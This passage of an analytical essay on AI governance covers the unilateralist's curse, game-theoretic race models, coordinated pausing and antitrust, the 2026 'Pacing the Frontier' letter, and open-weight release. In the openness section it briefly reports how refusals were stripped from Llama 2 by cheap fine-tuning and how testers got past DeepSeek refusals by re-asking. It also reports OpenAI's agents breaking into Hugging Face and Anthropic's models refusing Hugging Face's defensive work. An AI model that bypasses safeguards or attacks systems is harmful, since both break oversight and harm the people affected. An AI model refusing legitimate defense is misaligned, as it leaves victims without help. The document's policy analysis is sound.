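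Their remaining suggestion is that actors defer to a group procedure while keeping their own opinions, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any procedure helps. Letting the tallest actor decide, for example, would reduce the error rate to that of one person, but nobody would accept that rule. More plausibly, the actors could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or set up a new procedure, as the biologists before Asilomar did. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals began to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons. The screening had no legal force, but a single author or editor no longer decided whether to publish such a paper.

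Even without a vote, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if she thinks most of the others would approve. This works badly if she assumes they agree with her, but it should restrain people who know they are unusually optimistic. Deferring to national law has a different weakness when a project affects the whole world, because each country then becomes one of the actors that can go ahead alone, and the most permissive country decides whether the project happens.

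### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should be allowed to vote if a majority decides. The simplest answer is everyone able to carry out the project, since they are fairly easy to identify and are the ones who have to comply. But two out of three capable actors might favour a project that almost all of the millions affected by it oppose, so the vote might morally belong to everyone affected. If the aim is an accurate decision, it might instead belong to everyone competent to judge, whether or not they could carry out the project themselves.

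Limiting the vote to those able to act also biases it. Someone who decided years ago that a project was a bad idea probably never acquired the means to carry it out, so she would have no vote. This objection is particularly strong for frontier AI, because most people who thought that nobody should build AGI did not found companies to build it, and a vote among the heads of those companies would exclude most of these sceptics.

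If the vote is widened, outsiders may lack the facts they need, and sometimes nobody can safely supply them, according to a footnote in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). The draft suggests that the experts could imagine what outsiders would choose if they knew, but then the experts would again hold the real authority. There is also a case for excluding some actors who could go ahead alone. If four countries agree to abide by a vote and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth help decide what the others do.

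### Do AI developers fit the model?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the curse to superintelligence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. In the original model, everyone is equally cautious and the one who proceeds has merely made the largest error. Real developers also differ in how much risk they will accept, which is another reason one might go ahead when it shouldn't.

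The curse can affect even a technology that only a few companies can afford, since four actors are enough for an even chance of error in the worked example. The number of actors may also be rising. Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, noted in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that more developers were at or near the frontier, although training costs had risen and companies had become more secretive. Chatham House, a London policy institute, also expects the industry to become harder for one or two actors to dominate. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could not afford a frontier training run, so 72 is much too high a value for N today.

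The errors are unlikely to be independent. Developers read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire one another's staff. Shared errors weaken the curse, because five people who make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one, but they weaken the remedy more. Suppose that the errors of the five actors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that someone wrongly proceeds falls from 58% to about 41%, while the chance that a majority wrongly approves rises from 3% to about 11%. Adding voters helps only a little. In Li and Hai's model, the error rate of a majority can't fall below

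Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 84% and a correlation of 0.5, that floor is about 8%.

Li and Hai measured such correlations in 28 language models, which judged whether claims, solutions and computer programs were correct. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so a developer who asks one model the same safety question several times learns almost nothing more. Li and Hai also show that when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence of quality than a vote with some dissent. Their results come from AI models on four kinds of test question, and company leaders' judgments may be more or less correlated than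 those of the models.

Developers also have a financial interest in releasing early. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), points out that companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money. The 2013 draft treats self-interest as a separate source of wrong decisions, which adds to the curse. If commercial pressure raises each developer's estimate by half a standard error, a single developer wrongly proceeds 31% of the time, and at least one of five does so 84% of the time. A majority of the five approves the bad project 17% of the time, up from 3% without the pressure. Voting averages out errors that differ between voters, but not the effect of an incentive they all share. This is a good reason to include some voters who don't profit from the release.

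Many developers and governments would reject another premise, that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. Anthropic, for example, argues that the consequences of advanced AI depend heavily on whether the United States or China leads. A developer who believes this may judge a system dangerous and still build it, because she thinks a rival's version would be worse. Her decision then isn't a mistake about V, and a stricter threshold would not change it.

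Finally, the model covers one decision, but developers can reconsider a refusal whenever they like, while some approvals, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be undone. If the five actors in the example judged the same bad project each year, with new independent errors, the chance that someone would have gone ahead within three years would be over 90%. In practice a developer's errors this year will resemble last year's, so the real figure would be lower. Still, if anyone can start a project, a single approval at any time is enough. Even when an approval is reversible, undoing it takes effort, and actors who disagree may waste more by starting and stopping the project in turn.

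### Institutions that already handle the problem

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, accepted the argument but questioned how often it matters. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016), he observes that societies have long experience of people acting on poor judgement and have built institutions that tolerate it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. Entrepreneurs are usually wrong to expect success, but the economy benefits when they try. A city could perhaps afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but Armstrong thinks one is very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objects.

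He thinks the curse does matter when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when the technology is new. He gives future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. He worries more about big technology companies than small ones because they can release a product to so many people at once that governments may find it hard to withdraw it.

Armstrong's malaria example suggests asking of any AI decision whether someone later in the process can still say no. An engineer who proposes a risky training run does little harm if a competent approver reviews it, and limiting access to selected users gives a company time to find faults before a public release. The decision to publish weights has no later stage at which someone could stop it. Internal deployment may not have one either, if nobody outside the company knows about it.

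### Would rational actors correct for it?

Economists who study strategic voting object that the model's actors are naive, since each follows her own estimate without asking what the others' inaction implies. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed juries that need a unanimous verdict and showed that a rational juror considers what must be true for her vote to matter. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who could publish a dangerous paper.

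Suppose the paper is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each of five researchers gets a private hint, good or bad, that is right 84% of the time. If all of them published on a good hint, one researcher's choice would matter only when the other four had bad hints. In that case, the chance that the paper is beneficial would be under 1% even if her own hint were good, so she should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way and nobody ever publishes, she learns nothing about the others' hints from their silence and should trust her own.

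With these numbers, the stable outcome is for each researcher to publish with a probability of 46% when her hint is good. A harmful paper then comes out about 32% of the time, compared with 58% for naive researchers. The figure stays close to 32% however many researchers there are, whereas a large group of naive researchers is almost certain to publish a harmful paper.

This is a weak defence of unilateral action, though. The rational researchers also suppress a beneficial paper about 8% of the time, and averaged over both kinds of paper, they do worse than if they had let one of them decide. A majority vote would be wrong only 3% of the time for either kind of paper. Reaching the stable outcome also takes a lot of practice. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter found in 2003 that oil companies bidding for offshore drilling rights do allow for the winner's curse, but those companies bid repeatedly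 and later find out how much oil there was. A developer deciding whether to release the first model of its kind has had no such practice.

### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a more troubling objection, that many people we now admire acted alone when most of their peers disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought he should not, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 draft adds that the principle of conformity could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

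*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the list with Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Its author argues that people who act alone already face plenty of discouragement, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of having a better idea, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the author prefers arguments about the specific harm.

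Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. We may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage. Excessive deference to authority may have offset the curse in the past, but it has weakened in science, where originality now wins prizes. The draft also suggests that innovators may have been lucky. Over the centuries they may in effect have placed one large bet on the benefits of science, and the fact that it paid off doesn't prove that it was wise. One reader of the LessWrong essay similarly argued that acting alone can be good for a long time and then suddenly stop being good once a single invention can do permanent harm.

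The best reply in Ellsberg's case is that the imagined vote should include people who had no access to the papers. Many of those with access had taken part in what the papers exposed, so they were hardly neutral judges of the common good. Most of the people who suffered because of the war had no access, and if they are counted, he may well have had a majority. By the same reasoning, an AI company's employee who reveals a hidden danger need not defer to her colleagues, although she should consider whether the disclosure would itself help someone to cause harm. Her disclosure also gives other people the information they need to decide about the risk, whereas a developer who releases a risky system exposes them to it before they can decide.

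The 2013 draft contains another objection that the published paper leaves out. A norm against acting alone helps groups hold together, including groups that outsiders want broken up. The draft's example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. A few leading AI developers who agreed to release nothing without one another's approval might lift the curse among themselves, but they could also use the agreement to keep out competitors or hide what they had built.

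## Racing: when competition overrides a developer's own judgment

In a race dynamic, each developer cuts precautions for fear that a rival will finish first. Developers may do this even when they all know that their systems could cause a catastrophe. The remedies for the unilateralist's curse don't address this problem, because they are meant for developers who have misjudged the danger. Pooling risk estimates, for example, would change nothing when the estimates already agree.

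Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

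A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake her, the other team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

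s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps her in the lead, which is her lead divided by the enmity (s = Δ/e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, her safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Both teams know that figure. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the other team's is 0.2. They would get 1 and 0.5 if both took full precautions, but then the other team could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to just under 0.8. The leader can take more precautions and still win if it is further ahead or if the teams care less about who wins. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the danger disappears.

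The table gives the average chance of disaster for different numbers of teams and states of knowledge. The percentages come from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with µ = 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
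| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, more teams mean that the best two are likely to be closer together. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

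Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and that when enmity between teams is high, publishing everyone's capability is less safe than secrecy. This would be awkward for anyone who wants outsiders to supervise AI developers, because supervision depends on disclosure.

### Later models

The result about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side some chance of winning. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a small advantage determines the winner. If decisiveness is very high, they get the same formula as Armstrong and colleagues. As it falls, a team gains less by cutting precautions, and public information eventually becomes safer than secrecy.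 In one of their examples, this change comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a team with a net lead of 0.2 would win about 77% of the time.

The case for making developers disclose what they have built depends partly on how fast takeoff is. A fast takeoff makes the race more decisive, so disclosure might push developers to race harder. In a slow takeoff, disclosure probably helps. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can cause the disaster too, which is closer to an industry where several companies run powerful models. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the burden of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit.

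In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two rival states that can wait until they understand a technology better, and find that this option changes which races are the most dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it uses the technology while still behind, despite the risk, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. A policy that keeps a hostile and capable rival slightly behind, as export controls on chips might, could therefore increase the danger. They also find that making a technology safer can encourage states to use riskier versions of it, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

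A little experimental evidence supports the point about falling behind. In a preregistered study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. Their unsafe choices were more closely linked to the state of the competition than to the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Participants in a simple game stand to lose far less than a company or a country, so the result is only suggestive.

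Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can speed up or stop at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader voluntarily stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

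Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts. But the firms in this model care only about their own profits, and a risk that is small compared with those profits may be intolerable to everyone else. Unlike real developers, they also agree on the size of the risk, so the model leaves out the unilateralist's curse.

### Does talk of a race create one?

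These models take enmity and the rival's strength as given, but people can exaggerate both. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the rhetoric of a race carries its own risks, including corner-cutting and conflict. In the racing model, for example, if speeches about the horror of a rival's victory raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, a developer who leads by 0.2 halves her safety level, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Inflated reports of the rival's progress also lead her to reduce safety, because they make her lead look smaller.

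Some of the rhetoric comes from companies that benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI.

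Governments have raced before against rivals who were further behind than they thought. In the late 1950s, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

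This is a good argument for checking claims about a rival before acting on them, but a weaker one against racing itself, because some rivals are real and keeping quiet about them does not slow them down.

### If one side stops

The usual reply to any call for restraint is that slowing down hands the lead to someone worse. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, argued this in October 2026, saying that there was no "magical kill switch" and that America's adversaries would continue even if it slowed down, according to MeriTalk. Rendall and colleagues fear that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

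The racing model helps show what the argument depends on. Take the same two teams, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and suppose that the leader stops cutting corners. If her rival carries on as before, with a safety level of 0.2, it wins and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If the rival takes all the precautions it can while still winning, the chance falls to about 20%. If the leader withdraws altogether and the rival has nobody left to beat, it can take full precautions. The leader's own payoff in these three cases is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 0.4 if she races. (Armstrong and colleagues do not work through these cases, but they follow from the model.)

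The argument against stopping therefore holds only if the rival would keep hurrying after the leader stopped. If one of three or more developers stops, the others still have each other to beat. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one company slows to a safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. In his main example, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule for all three on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Requiring each company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without slowing down, would lower it only to 54%.

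Gan takes several of these inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of commercial rivalry so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful, and its result matches what most people in the industry seem to believe.

Racing has another drawback, even for the side that wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that researchers use each generation of AI to study safety. If the next generation arrives twice as fast, they have half as long to learn from the current one, so they know less about safety at every level of capability. A government that races so that more careful people control AI needs to weigh this loss against that benefit.

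### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to the charter, the details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances. It has not publicly invoked the clause.

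The two-team example shows why such a promise could work, since withdrawal leaves even the leader better off than racing. But the clause applies only to rivals who share OpenAI's values, and towards whom it therefore has little enmity. Races against those rivals are already less dangerous unless they are very close. The clause does not help in a race against a company or country that OpenAI distrusts.

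It might also be illegal to carry out. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly suspicious of agreements to limit output. A good motive may not help. In 1978 engineers defended a professional rule against bidding on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. A company may leave a market on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a competitor to do so.

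Anthropic's safety framework used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Antitrust law was no obstacle to this commitment, because Anthropic made it alone. Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

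This is close to what the leader does in the racing model, where a team takes only the precautions that its lead allows. Anthropic itself judges whether its safeguards are adequate and whether its lead is significant. If leading developers are only a few months apart, as Bostrom thinks, Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead. It had a reasonable case that stopping alone would achieve little. But the promise was supposed to bind Anthropic when stopping would hurt the company, and it withdrew the promise before that situation arose.

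### Stopping together

If developers paused together, none would fall behind the others by stopping. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that starts when a frontier model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design biological weapons. The developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related publications. It notifies the other developers, directly or through a third party, and they do the same with their own similar models. All the developers investigate the danger and add safeguards, and they resume work only once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

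Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The last column below applies general antitrust principles to them.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who judges that a model has failed | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer, or testers it chooses | Low, if each really decides alone |
| Joint agreement | A pact among developers | Whoever the pact names | High |
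| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but competitors still coordinate through the auditor |
| Law | A legal duty, with penalties | Developers or officials, as the law provides | Low, because the state requires the pause |

The shared auditor looks like the best version that needs no new law. A developer that tests its own model has a strong incentive to find that it passed, and an auditor with several clients can warn all of them at once. But the auditor needs a standard, and Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and which models are similar enough to pause. Developers would argue about both questions just when a pause was most expensive. A survey of 51 experts that they cite found 93% agreement that AGI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this is easy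 to agree to while "sufficiently" is undefined.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent it. A Lawfare article surveys proposals for safe harbours, which would protect specified kinds of safety cooperation from prosecution.

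The law has some justification, however, because companies that agree to hold back new models go on selling the old ones with less fear that a competitor will undercut them. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of pacing have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. A safe harbour would need a supervisor who can tell a safety pause from a cartel, which would require much of the developers' technical knowledge.

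### The appeal to government

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison reported 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

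The letter followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They also did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who should judge whether that point had been reached. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped to attract signatures from people who disagree about when to slow down, and it avoided conflict with antitrust law, which generally allows competitors to petition the government together. But the letter did not commit the companies to any action.

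Fist, Khan and colleagues replied with a more definite plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They add that any measure should avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, which is what starts the race in the model. They are not certain that pacing AI research would do more good than harm, so they want the government to prepare for it without yet committing to it.

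Amodei went further than the letter in an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Competitors would have to agree to coordinate on pace, which raises the antitrust problem again unless a government requires or approves the coordination.

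Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without specifying when xAI would slow down or who would decide. According to ETV Bharat, however, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns.

Public statements of support might still help. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms may either race or hold back, a firm that believes its rival will hold back has reason to do the same. But the firm has to keep believing this even if it suspects that its rival is hiding something, and a statement that a company can make without giving anything up is weak evidence of what that company will do when it is ahead.

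The White House offered little encouragement. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Apart from talks between the United States and China, the main result that month was the voluntary White House accord, which six companies signed. In November 2026 Gan still described it as the industry's latest response. The accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in his model each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

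## Openness: when publication hands the decision to everyone

Even if the leading developers agreed on a pace and kept to it, one developer outside the agreement could publish a capable model. Anyone with suitable hardware could then decide how to use it, and the developer would have no further say.

Developers can publish several different things, which give outsiders very different powers.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders gain | What they still lack |
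|---|---|---|
| Research | Ideas and results to build on | Chips, data, engineering skill |
| Code | Working software | Chips, and usually the data |
| Training data | A way to check what the model learned from | Chips and code |
| Weights | The finished model, to run and alter | Knowledge of how to train the next one |
| Safety methods | Ways to test and control their own models | The developer's model |
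| Plans and capabilities | Warning of what is coming | Any power to change it |

Companies often call a model open source when they have published only its weights. Some attach a licence that forbids certain uses, which may restrain a business but won't stop a criminal.

### Bostrom's analysis

When Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), most leading AI companies presented their research at conferences and released some of their code. He asked whether the world would be better off if they published more. He was mainly thinking of code and scientific ideas, and did not discuss model weights separately.

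Bostrom expected openness to do a little good in the short run. Publishing software lets more people use it at almost no extra cost, but much of it was already public. Over a somewhat longer period, openness also affects how much research companies do. A company has less reason to fund an invention it can't keep to itself, but it may earn money from services that go with the invention, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom concluded that requiring every developer to be open might either speed up or slow down progress, while one developer choosing to be more open would probably speed it up. He thought faster progress would be good on balance at this stage, despite concerns such as autonomous weapons and surveillance.

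He was less hopeful about the long run, when developers approach superintelligence. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in their chips and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to build and test a way to control it. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months, but one with a few weeks' lead can do so only by letting a less careful rival overtake it. The leader has the same problem if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With more developers near the front, at least one is also more likely to go ahead without safeguards, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

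The two-team racing model gives an idea of the size of this effect. In that model, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If publication cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%.

Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom accepts that openness spreads control, but he isn't sure who would gain. If computing power is the main constraint, publishing algorithms mainly helps those who can buy chips, mostly rich companies and governments. If only one idea is missing, a small group that has it could take everything else from published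 work.

Bostrom also worries about many independent actors having powerful technology. Some future invention, such as an engineered microbe, might be easy to release and extremely hard to defend against, so every additional person who could make it would increase the danger. AI systems built from the same published code might also share the same flaw, which would undermine some people's hope that many systems would keep one another in check. He adds that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

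His best argument for openness concerns self-deception. A developer soon learns if its system is less capable than it thought, because the system fails at tasks. It may not learn that the system is unsafe until it is too late. Outside critics are therefore more useful for judging safety than for judging capability. He concludes that developers should share safety methods freely and be open about their goals and how they are governed. Publishing capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify a race.

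Research and code published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so a developer might start open and close later. But if it can close later, nobody can rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits. Such a promise would be valuable if rivals believed it, because they would mind losing less. In the racing model, halving enmity to 0.25 would exactly cancel the effect of halving the lead.

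### Why weights are different

A rival who reads a paper still needs the chips and money to train a model, but someone who downloads the weights does not. This difference matters more now than it did in 2017, because few people can now pay for a frontier training run themselves.

The developer also gives up most of its means of preventing harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, lists these losses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026). A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when someone finds a way round them, and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer.

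The only remaining safeguards are inside the model, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. Users can reverse this by training the model a little more. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and a budget under $200. Sometimes users don't even need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

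A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this with material on biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, though they could use such information if a user supplied it. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can find and fix software faults well already has most of the skills an attacker needs.

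### The case for publishing

Open weights let outsiders study a model without its maker's permission. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on how models function internally, requires access to the weights. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may change or retire a model it hosts. A hospital can adapt an open model to its needs and run it on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone.

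People who distrust concentrated power have a broader reason to favor open weights. If only three or four companies run the best models, their staff decide what everyone else may ask, and at what price. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a widespread and justified fear that a few people would create AGI and determine its values. Open weights also protect users from governments. In June 2026 a US export control order made Anthropic suspend two of its models, and customers could not keep using them. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, which is why critics consider it dangerous.

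The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave supporters of openness a good example. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, apparently because the work looked too much like hacking. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said this forced it to turn to an open Chinese model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, because an open model helps whoever adapts faster, which isn't always the attacker. A company under attack also has no time to apply for special access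 to a closed model.

### From OpenAI's promise to GPT-2

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders said they would encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote privately to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything would help with recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk.

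So the founders had privately kept the option of becoming less open later, and the public learned this gradually. In October 2016 a New Yorker profile quoted Altman saying that OpenAI did not plan to release all of its source code, and in 2018 OpenAI said in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published only a version less than a tenth of the full model's size, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for evidence of misuse and worked with outside researchers studying the risks. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

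Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, since GPT-2's text often turned into nonsense. Other people could also build such a model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had made his own version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published theirs, which had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In practice, OpenAI's delay therefore lasted about six months, until people who disagreed with it published their own version. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but the delay would have ended the same way if it had been harmful.

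OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through its own servers. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, two days before it launched the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed product.

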